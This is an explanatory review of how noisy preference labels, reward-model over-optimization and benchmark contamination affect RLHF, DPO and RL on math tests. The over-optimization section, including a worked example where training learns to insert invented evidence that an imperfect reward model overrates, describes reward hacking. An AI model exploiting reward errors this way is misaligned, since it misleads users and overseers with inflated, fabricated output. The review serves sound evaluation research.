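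None of these experiments started from perfect labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. If even 25% were already wrong, flipping another 20% at random would bring the total to 35%. The experiments therefore measure only the harm from added noise. The noise already in the data could do more harm, but measuring that would require cleaner labels.

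Length-dependent flips did much more harm than random ones. At a flip rate of 10%, DPO's accuracy was 62.3% with random flips but 51.7% with length-dependent flips, barely better than guessing. A DPO variant designed to withstand noise scored 62.1% at that rate, but only 49.2% at 20% and 44.9% at 40%. *Impact of Preference Noise* found that the three kinds of noise it tested did similar harm, so an unusual pattern of errors is not always worse. Length probably matters because a model can easily detect it and so can learn the error.

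### One model and fourteen preference datasets

Artificial flips are a simplified version of the problem, since real datasets also differ in who labelled them and what those people wanted. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, measured the combined effect. They took Tülu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2 after SFT, and applied DPO to it separately with each of fourteen sets of preferences. Eleven benchmarks in six categories then measured the results. The table omits factual knowledge, where every model stayed within a point of the baseline:

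| Preferences | Source of labels | Pairs | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT baseline) | – | – | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| SHP-2 | Web votes | 500,000 | 47.7 | 40.3 | 62.2 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | 46.8 | 39.6 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | 50.2 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
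| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| PRM800k | People | 6,949 | 49.7 | 46.6 | 54.7 | 91.9 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | People | 9,686 | 47.6 | 43.3 | 56.1 | 90.7 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 46.0 | 43.6 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 48.2 | 46.5 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | AI | 19,465 | 49.1 | 43.4 | 57.7 | 89.5 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
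| Capybara | AI | 7,563 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 57.5 | 91.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| Orca | AI | 12,859 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 57.9 | 90.5 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| Nectar | AI | 180,099 | 47.8 | 43.2 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | AI | 60,908 | 48.8 | 46.5 | 67.6 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, separate scores | AI | 60,908 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Training on preferences from Chatbot Arena's visitors lowered the safety score by 33.7 points in the 2024 set, while training on Anthropic's preference data raised it by 1.3. The visitors' votes also brought some of the largest gains in following instructions, so they were not simply bad data. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the visitors prefer more toxic answers. The visitors may instead dislike refusals. The safety score combines ToxiGen and XSTest, and a model that had simply become more willing to comply would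 lose points on both.

Training on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, raised scores on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA by 12.7 points. The original dataset included questions from that test, but Ivison and colleagues say they used a version without them. Training on the average of GPT-4's separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness worked slightly better than using its single overall score.

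These results do not establish that AI labels are better than human ones, because the datasets also differ in size, prompts and answers. AlpacaFarm allows a closer comparison because it has both human and GPT-4 preferences. Training on the GPT-4 preferences gave an average score of 56.9, and training on the human preferences gave 56.2, but the GPT-4 set had twice as many pairs. Neither score differed much from the SFT baseline's 56.8.

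The quality of the answers seems to matter less than the labels and prompts. Ivison and colleagues built three sets of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs, one each with answers from strong, middling and weak models. After training, the average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively.

More data from the same source could strengthen both its good and bad effects. When the number of StackExchange pairs increased from 60,908 to 500,000, the truthfulness score rose from 56.2 to 67.4, but the coding score fell from 42.4 to 39.6. Larger datasets do not always make a side effect worse, though, since coding improved when Ivison and colleagues used more of the Nectar dataset.

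They also trained the same model with PPO on five of the datasets, using the same preference data as for DPO. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It was 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its 2.3-point advantage in safety came entirely from Chatbot Arena 2023, where the safety score was 79.4 with PPO and 67.3 with DPO. On the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other. The choice of algorithm can evidently limit the effect of a harmful preference without removing it.

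### Over-optimization of the reward model

Training against an imperfect reward model can eventually make answers worse while their reward keeps rising, which researchers call over-optimization. It can begin with ordinary random error, because the highest-scoring answers tend to be answers whose scores are too high. When true quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, only half of the apparent gain from picking high scores is real. Quality still rises in this simple case. It falls only if the errors become larger or more one-sided in the kind of text that training favors.

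In a split-half test, Anthropic trained two reward models on different halves of the data, and they eventually disagreed about the trained model. This is direct evidence that scores from the reward model used in training become inflated. Larger reward models were less prone to this. The test probably understates the problem, because both halves came from the same pool of workers. If the workers shared a bias, both reward models would have learned it, and their scores would have risen together.

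Another Anthropic result helps explain why the scores diverge. A reward model trained on all the helpfulness data predicted 74% of workers' choices between answers from early models, but only 67% between answers from models already trained with RLHF. Better answers are harder to tell apart, so the reward model is least accurate on the answers that training produces. This was one reason Anthropic collected new comparisons every week.

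Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a model can safely move for a given amount of preference data. Earlier experiments had found that true reward first rises with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and later declines. In a simplified model with independent, normally distributed rewards, Aouad and colleagues proved that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

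$$\sigma \sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With few comparisons, a larger $K$ cannot help and increases the risk of over-optimization. With many comparisons, a small $K$ leaves some of their information unused.

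Because of the logarithm, the returns from extra comparisons diminish rapidly. Aouad and colleagues tested this by training smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 choices made by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of human annotators. The best true reward grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which increases only 1.4-fold over that 500-fold range. The pattern held a little less closely when random choice on close pairs made 33.6% of the labels wrong. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a language model.

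Over-optimization can lower one benchmark score while another still rises. When Ivison and colleagues continued PPO for three passes through the prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising, but accuracy on GSM8K's math problems peaked after one pass and the score for following precise instructions peaked after half a pass. Lowering the KL penalty had a similar effect. AlpacaEval scores were highest at the lowest penalty, while GSM8K scores fell. Their reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 also judges AlpacaEval, so that benchmark was poorly suited to detecting the problem.

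### Why a better reward model may not help

Ivison and colleagues compared four reward models to see whether a more accurate one produces a better language model. The reward models had 13 or 70 billion parameters and were trained either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of about 260,000 pairs from six datasets. They tested each one on RewardBench, used it to choose the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, and then used it as the reward for PPO. The SFT model scored 46.0 on GSM8K.

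| Reward model | RewardBench | GSM8K, best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 60.5 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 60.5 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 67.0 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 67.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The most accurate reward model on RewardBench led to the lowest average score after PPO. With UltraFeedback data, the larger reward model raised the GSM8K score from 53 to 58 but the overall average by only 0.6 points. Using the 70B mixture reward model to choose among finished answers gave 67.5% on GSM8K, while PPO with the same reward model gave only 51.5%. Hou and colleagues also found much smaller gains from PPO than from choosing among finished answers. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because choosing the best of 16 answers gives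 the model 16 attempts, while the trained model gets one.

Part of the explanation may be that accuracy counts every error equally, while training reinforces the errors that receive the highest rewards. Suppose an SFT model writes ordinary answers 60% of the time, good answers 39% and answers with invented evidence 1%, with true rewards of 0, 1 and −1. A reward model scores the first two kinds correctly but gives answers with invented evidence a reward of 5. It still correctly ranks about 96% of pairs that contain two different kinds of answer. With $\beta = 1$, however, a model trained to the optimum would use invented evidence 47% of the time, and its average true reward would fall from 0.38 to −0.13.

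Suppose another reward model swaps the scores of good and ordinary answers on a fifth of prompts but always gives answers with invented evidence a reward of −1. It ranks only 81% of pairs correctly, yet the average true reward after training rises to 0.55. This less accurate reward model is better to train against because its mistakes are smaller and harder to exploit.

The prompts used in PPO also matter. When Ivison and colleagues used questions from GSM8K's own training set, PPO with a 70B reward model raised the test score from 46% to 62%. The smaller UltraFeedback reward model did worse on these questions than on UltraFeedback prompts, probably because the questions differed from its training data. Adding mathematics and programming prompts to the general mixture did not consistently help. One run on a Llama 3 model scored 40.6 on reasoning with the added prompts, compared with 60.8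 without them.

Accuracy is still useful for ruling out bad reward models. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, applied PPO to one 7-billion-parameter model with four different reward models. They tested the reward models on a cleaned version of HH-RLHF and had people compare the trained models' answers with the dataset's preferred ones:

| Reward model | Accuracy | Human judgements: win | Tie | Loss |
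|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3 | 51 | 24 | 25 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2 | 58 | 20 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0 | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| Starling-7B | 78.2 | 80 | 18 | 2 |

Reward during training was highest with Beaver and lowest with Starling, so ranking the runs by reward would have reversed the two extremes. Rewards from different models have no common scale, so their levels don't show which run went better. The wide range of accuracies may also explain why accuracy was more useful here than in Ivison and colleagues' comparison.

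### Cleaning labels and weighting annotators

If label errors limit the trained model, removing them should improve it. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 four times which answer was better in each of about 76,000 HH-RLHF training pairs. GPT-4 chose the originally rejected answer at least three times in 27% of pairs and chose each answer twice in 3%. In a test set of answers from Anthropic's later models, it reversed the original preference in 42% of pairs.

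Liu and colleagues adopted GPT-4's choices and removed the even splits, along with toxic preferred answers and empty or repeated ones. For both models they tried, DPO on the cleaned data earned a higher average reward on a mixed test set than DPO on the original data, rising from −10.1 to −9.4 for a Pythia model and from −9.3 to −9.0 for a Llama model. This is weak evidence that the original labels were wrong. The score came from Starling-34B, a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings, so it partly measures agreement with GPT-4. GPT-4 also weighed helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas Anthropic's workers had judged one at a time.

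Other researchers leave the labels alone and change the loss. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects for a known rate of random flips. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on a recorded label and $\mathcal{L}'$ the loss if that label were reversed, the corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L} - e\,\mathcal{L}'}{1-2e}$$

Averaged over random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on correct labels. But it does not recover lost information, and dividing by $1-2e$ makes the training signal more variable. *Provably Robust DPO* reports significantly higher win rates for the corrected loss than for ordinary DPO. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* found no advantage in experiments with ten random seeds. On Anthropic's data with 40% of labels flipped, the corrected loss had a win rate of 79.7%, compared with 79.6% for ordinary DPO and 82.1% for a different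 loss.

A further option is to trust some annotators more than others. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate how reliable each annotator is without knowing the right answers. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the correct labels, estimates each annotator's error rates from it, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats. Suppose one annotator who is right 90% of the time prefers A, and two who are right 60% of the time prefer B. If both answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds for A are

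$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 4$$

The method therefore chooses A with 80% probability, although a majority vote would choose B. It drops pairs it classifies as ties and gives more training weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on two human-labelled datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with two models and three preference-training algorithms. It raised 32 of 36 benchmark scores, 15 of them significantly, compared with treating all annotators equally. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose in all 12 comparisons. The gains were between 1.1 and 3.0 points with DPO and larger with SimPO, a variant of DPO that performed very badly on HelpSteer2 without the method.

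Training on HelpSteer2 with ordinary DPO lowered Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate from 30.3% to 28.8%, while the weighted version raised it to 31.8%. Better use of the same labels can turn a small loss into a small gain. However, the starting point for comparison was Meta's finished instruction model, not an SFT baseline.

Much of the benefit seems to come from finding better labels and discarding ambiguous pairs. On MultiPref, the method classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal weighting. In the Llama 3 experiment with DPO, the length-controlled win rate was 35.6% with ordinary labels, 36.1% after removing the pairs annotators felt least confident about, and 37.5% with the reliability-based labels alone. Weighting the pairs as well as using the reliability-based labels raised it to 38.3%.

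HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues had to treat each position in the list of labels as one person, which makes those reliability estimates less trustworthy. A deeper limitation, on any dataset, is that the method infers reliability from how well an annotator's choices fit everyone else's. If most annotators prefer flattering answers, it will rate them as reliable and give less weight to the few who don't.

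## Overlap between mathematics benchmarks and training data

Benchmark questions sometimes appear in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. This raises the model's scores and can either inflate or hide the gain from a later training stage. In the best-documented case, a model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family gained more than 20 points on an older mathematics test even when reinforcement learning rewarded its answers at random. On an exam held after the model's release, random rewards added little, while correct rewards still helped.

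### Verbatim, reworded and same-type overlap

Verbatim overlap means that the training data contains a benchmark question word for word, apart from formatting. Reworded overlap means that the problem appears in different words, for example with coins in place of apples. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) counts a training question as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. Same-type overlap means that the training data contains different problems of the same kind, such as problems from earlier exams in the competition that supplies the test.

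The simplest test for a leak is to search the training data for word sequences that also appear in the benchmark. A 40-word question contains 33 sequences of eight consecutive words, and a training text that shares many of them probably contains the question. The test takes little enough computation to run on millions of documents, but it is easy to defeat, because changing every eighth word of the question, five words in all, leaves no shared eight-word sequence.

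Similarity search can find reworded test questions in the training data. A model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the search retrieves the training texts closest to each test question. Someone then has to check the matches, because two texts on the same topic can pose different problems.

Question completion can detect overlap without access to the training data. The researcher gives the model the opening of a question and checks whether it writes the rest word for word or gives the right answer anyway. If the missing text was hard to guess, success is strong evidence that the question was in the training data. Failure is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

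Researchers can also write new questions and compare models' scores on them with their scores on the original benchmark. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned about 1,000 questions to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Accuracy on the new set, GSM1k, was up to 8% lower than on GSM8K. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was far from perfect (a squared rank correlation of 0.36).

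A model's scores on original and altered benchmark questions can differ slightly even if the originals were not in its training data. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) compared original GSM8K questions with versions that had different numbers. Gemma 2 2B made reasoning errors on 6% more of the altered questions, and Qwen2.5 7B on about 1% more. Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini did 2% better on the altered questions, and memorising the original answers cannot explain that improvement.

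Testing a model on new questions does not control for practice on questions of the same type, because that practice helps with new questions too. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates each problem from a space of more than $10^{15}$ possibilities per task, so the problem almost certainly did not appear in a model's training data. A model trained on the same kinds of puzzle would still do better, and Srivastava and colleagues count that as genuine learning. Whether it is depends on what the score is used to show. Practice on old competition papers is a fair way to get good at that competition, but the resulting score may be weak evidence of reasoning ability elsewhere.

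### How Amazon screened Rufus-Air's data

Chang and colleagues screened Rufus-Air's nine million SFT examples against the benchmarks they planned to report. For ten tests, mostly of agents and instruction following, they took about 20 eight-word phrases from each question and flagged any training example that contained at least half the phrases from one question. They removed 3,529 examples, 3,321 of them from a single synthetic collection of command-line tasks. They inspected and kept another 11,874 flagged examples, which shared only standard testing code with one programming task.

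Chang and colleagues searched more thoroughly for leaks in mathematics and graduate-level science, where they considered them most likely. By comparing every eight-word phrase, they found 26 matching pairs of a training example and a test question, 25 from AIME 2024 and one from AIME 2026. A similarity search, followed by manual review, confirmed another 42, so phrase matching alone had missed 62% of the 68 confirmed pairs. Most of the 68 involved copied or lightly reformatted AIME 2024 problems. The researchers removed the borderline cases as well, 658 examples in total.

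A few dozen leaked examples among nine million could still matter, because a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. Chang and colleagues ran the same screen on the prompts for each reinforcement learning stage. They acknowledge that it cannot rule out all leakage. It also does not cover the text that another company used to pretrain the base model.

AIME 2026 is a further check for leaked problems, because the exam took place after the base model's release. The SFT model scored 90.8% on AIME 2025 and 90.0% on AIME 2026, so there is no sign that leaked problems inflated the older score. Reinforcement learning on reasoning then lowered the scores to 88.0% and 87.4%, a change of less than one problem on each exam, so this stage produced no gain that a leak could explain.

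### When a leak changes the measured gain

Suppose a share $c$ of the test questions leaked, the model recalls the answer to a leaked question with probability $m$, and it solves any question it doesn't recall with probability $p$. Its expected score is then

$$S = p + c\,m\,(1-p)$$

The second term is the inflation. It depends on the model's ability as well as its recall, because recalling an answer does not raise the score when the model would have solved the problem anyway.

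The following figures are invented. In each case, 40% of the old questions leaked, and the SFT model recalls half of those and solves 50% of the rest. The fresh questions are equally hard, and none leaked.

| Effect of reinforcement learning (invented) | Old questions: after SFT | After RL | Gain on old questions | Gain on fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability rises to 60%, recall stays at 50% | 60 | 68 | 8 | 10 |
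| Ability rises to 60%, recall rises to 90% | 60 | 74.4 | 14.4 | 10 |
| Ability stays at 50%, recall rises to 90% | 60 | 68 | 8 | 0 |

If a model recalls leaked answers equally often before and after reinforcement learning, most of the effect of recall on the measured gain cancels, and the gain slightly understates the real improvement. If reinforcement learning draws out answers the model had memorised but seldom used, the measured gain overstates the improvement. An 8-point gain on questions that may have leaked could therefore reflect a real improvement of 10 points or none, and only questions written after the training data was collected can distinguish the two. Even that comparison is imperfect, because newer questions are often harder.

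Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, created leaks on purpose. They took half of the questions from each of six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, and added them to the SFT data with solutions from a stronger reasoning model. They then applied GRPO with clean data. The average scores were:

| Starting model | SFT data | After SFT | After GRPO | Gain |
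|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Clean | 38.41 | 40.53 | +2.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | With leaked questions | 47.23 | 45.55 | −1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Clean | 33.25 | 35.37 | +2.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | With leaked questions | 40.68 | 41.68 | +1.00 |

The leak in the SFT data raised SFT scores by 7 to 9 points, several times the gain from reinforcement learning. With the leak, reinforcement learning improved Llama's score by less and lowered Qwen's, so such a leak can make reinforcement learning look less useful than it is. Leaking the questions only during GRPO had no consistent effect. Qwen's final score was 0.8 points lower than with clean data, and Llama's was 2.2 points higher. The runs were short, and longer training on leaked questions might have a larger effect.

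### Gains from random rewards

An odd result revealed the opposite case, in which reinforcement learning appears to draw out stored answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with five different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model specialised in mathematics. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
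|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 | +27.1 |
| A specific wrong answer | +24.1 |
| A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | +13.8 |

On AIME 2024, rewards for correct answers raised the model's score by 15.3 points, while random rewards and rewards for wrong answers each raised it by 10.2. On AIME 2025, which took place after the model's training data ended, rewards for correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The rewards that ignored correctness also mostly failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

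Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule in PPO and GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability, typically to 20% of its current value. Random rewards raise and lower each probability equally often, so the changes cancel out until the probability reaches a limit, where clipping tends to move it back. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6 and stays near 0.5. A token at 0.85 has a lower limit of 0.68, but its upper limit would be 1.02, and a probability cannot exceed 1. Clipping therefore tends to move this token's probability only upward, which makes the model more confident in what it already tends to write.

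Shao and colleagues point to the model's existing tendency to write code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons in Python without running it, and its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it did and 28.0% when it didn't. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers that used code from 65% to over 90%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, an increase to 90% would have added about 8 points, and an increase to 100% would have added 11.5. More frequent code reasoning can therefore explain at most about half of the 21.4-point gain, unless the code answers also became more accurate.

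### Questions that Qwen2.5 could finish

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed that the model was recalling the benchmark. They gave three pretrained models the first 60% of each question and counted how often the model wrote the remaining 40% exactly:

| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
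| AMC (school competition) | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also often reached the right answer when given only part of the question. On AMC, its accuracy was 53% with the full text and 43% with only the first 40% of it. Its responses to partial questions contained coherent solutions and sometimes valid Python, which suggests that its training data included the benchmark problems with worked solutions. Some of the code may itself have been memorised, so code reasoning and recall are compatible explanations.

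Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in a separate audit, *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Given the first 80% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right answer on 58.0% of MATH500 and 0.0% of AIME 2025. A Llama model scored 2.8% and 0.0%. To check whether Qwen models are simply good at finishing questions, Tu and colleagues ran the same test on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 12.5% of those questions exactly, and the Llama model completed 19.9%.

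The contrast between 58% and 0% is somewhat exaggerated because AIME 2025 is much harder than MATH500. Even with the full questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 5 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems in Wu and colleagues' best setting for it, so it had few correct answers to lose when the questions were cut short. How often the model can complete a partial question is better evidence, particularly when comparing two years of the same exam. It completed 6 of 30 questions from AIME 2024 and none from AIME 2025. The completion rate also depends on how much of the question is shown. Given 80% of each AIME 2025 question, even Llama wrote the rest exactly for 3 of 30, probably because competition questions often end in stock phrases.

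### A clean test with wrong rewards

Wu and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on problems the model could not have memorized. They wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100, their squares and cubes, and fractions. The expressions take between 1 and 20 steps to work out. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with 5 steps and tested it on another 300, then did the same with 10 steps.

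Exact answers often have many decimals, so a reward only for exact matches would almost never be positive. The reward for an output $a$ when the correct answer is $b$ was therefore

$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min\big(|a-b|,\,1\big) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an output of 100.5 earns about 0.75 and an output of 110 earns 0.45.

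With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, or rewards for a common wrong answer, training was unstable and produced small gains at most, which faded as the expressions grew from 5 to 10 steps. When Wu and colleagues inverted the reward, so that correct answers earned the least, performance collapsed. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct showed a similar pattern, although it never outperformed the best of 16 attempts by its own untrained version.

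This is strong evidence that random rewards do not teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence that recall caused the whole gain on MATH500, because the arithmetic test and MATH500 differ in more than contamination. Choosing a better approach often helps with a competition problem, but a long calculation offers little choice of approach. The same program also generated the training and test expressions, so the gain from correct rewards includes the effect of practice on the same type of problem.

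Wu and colleagues found that the prompt format used for the baseline also contributed to the MATH500 gain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with the questions in the official chat format, which the pretrained model had never learned, and 72.2% with the questions in plain text. Removing the format thus added 21.6 points without any training, almost exactly what random rewards had added in Shao and colleagues' experiment. Much of the apparent gain may come from the model getting used to the format rather than getting better at solving or recalling the problems.

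### Do the gains persist on newer questions?

In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply that reinforcement learning also helps on tests without signs of leakage. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards for correct answers, for correct format alone, or for format and a moderate length. They used MATH500, AIME 2024 and AMC as the older tests, and AIME 2025, LiveMathBench and MinervaMath as the tests without signs of leakage. MinervaMath is not new, but Wu and colleagues found almost no recall of it.

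| Reward | Average on older tests | Gain | Average on tests without signs of leakage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 36.6 | – | 5.2 | – |
| Correct answer | 53.0 | +16.4 | 16.3 | +11.1 |
| Format only | 51.6 | +15.0 | 14.6 | +9.4 |
| Format and length | 56.8 | +20.2 | 18.8 | +13.6 |

The gain from correct rewards was 5.3 points smaller on the tests without signs of leakage. Those tests are also much harder, so the difference may not be due to recall of leaked problems. The model's score on them tripled, which recall cannot easily explain.

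However, format can explain much of the gain on these tests of fresh questions, since rewarding format alone produced 85% of it. Wu and colleagues' scores for the untrained model on the same three benchmarks average 7.0 with the chat format and 12.8 without it, so switching to plain text would have brought much of the improvement without training. A gain on fresh questions is good evidence against recall, but it does not prove that the model has become better at mathematics.

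Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that random rewards also produced gains in Llama and QwQ models, and concluded that contamination alone cannot explain the effect. They also calculated that clipping is too weak to act as a useful training signal and mainly makes outputs more predictable. QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen2.5, so only the Llama result is evidence from another model family, and it conflicts with what Shao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues found. Chen and colleagues also relied mainly on MATH500, so it would be useful to compare results on old and fresh problems next.

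*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the recall explanation by locating layers that seem to switch the model from reasoning to memorised answers. Its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. But the model could also start getting a question right because it has learned the answer format, so this criterion partly assumes the paper's conclusion.

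### What carries over to RLHF

Nearly all of this evidence concerns RLVR, and most of it concerns pretrained models that had not been through SFT. The format problem should be much smaller in RLHF, which usually starts from a model already trained to answer in a chat. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had that training, scored 82.2% on MATH500 with the chat format and 83.6% without it, and rewards that ignored correctness barely improved the model.

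Recall of memorized solutions could still distort the gains measured after RLHF. A reward model that gives higher scores to correct or confident solutions will also give them to memorized ones, and training then makes the model more likely to write those solutions. Tülu 3's large gains from DPO were on GSM8K and MATH, which are both old tests, so a comparison on new questions would help show whether recall contributed.

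Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade results allow a rough version of that comparison. RLHF raised the average score of three models by 2.2 points on AIME 2024 and 2.1 points on AIME 2025. Such similar gains would be expected if recall had contributed little. But the models came out after both exams, so their training data could have included either, and a gain of about 2 points amounts to less than one problem.

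Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for RLVR that they say also suits RLHF. Developers would search their training data for each benchmark, check whether the model can complete the benchmark's questions when given openings of several lengths, and report results on at least one benchmark whose questions it cannot complete. They would still report results from contaminated benchmarks, but label them as measures of memory.

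### Reworded duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Standard screening of training data can miss almost all reworded benchmark questions. Spiesberger and colleagues used embeddings and a model judge to search all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for duplicates of coding problems. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the CodeForces competition problems they checked. They then tried published screening methods, including those of Olmo 3's developers, on these duplicates. Together, the methods removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

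They also found that the data for Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning stage contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic verbatim. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles on which the model's developers report scores. The developers have since fixed this leak. A leak that enters only at this stage affects the score after the stage but not the score before it, so it can directly inflate the measured gain.

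Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of duplicates by fine-tuning Olmo 3 on one half of a benchmark and testing it on both halves. On MuSR, which asks questions about stories such as murder mysteries, training on exact or reworded duplicates raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves, but scores on related benchmarks mostly did not change. The model had apparently learned how to handle this type of question, so a new set of questions in the same style would not have revealed the contamination. Training on non-duplicate texts with similar embeddings brought almost no gain.

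Spiesberger and colleagues found that accuracy on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points even when duplicates made up 4 in 10,000 training examples, a rate they estimated from real data. They had found no duplicates of MuSR itself in Olmo 3's data, so the result shows what such a leak could do, not how inflated Olmo 3's score is. The effect varied between benchmarks, and none of them tested mathematics, so its size for AIME or MATH is unknown. Mathematics training data does contain many problems of the same type as those in the benchmarks. DeepScaleR, the dataset that Shao and colleagues and Xin and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, includes AIME problems from 1984 to 2023.

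### Can a detector find a leak after reinforcement learning?

Outsiders who cannot search the training data have to look for traces of it in the model. Most detectors rely on the model giving higher probability to text it has seen. Wang and colleagues tested ten detectors on the models they had deliberately contaminated. They measured how often each detector scored a leaked question higher than a clean one. Random guessing would score 50%.

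After SFT on leaked questions, several simple detectors reached about 73%, and one that assumes access to similar training data reached 89%. After GRPO, every detector did worse, and longer training made the traces of the leak fainter. Most of the leak's benefit remained, since the contaminated Qwen model still scored 5 points higher than the clean one. Wang and colleagues attribute the fainter traces to clipping, partly because a simpler training method left the traces intact until they added clipping to it. PPO-based RLHF also uses clipping, so it could hide a leak in the same way, but the result may not extend to DPO, which has no such clipping.

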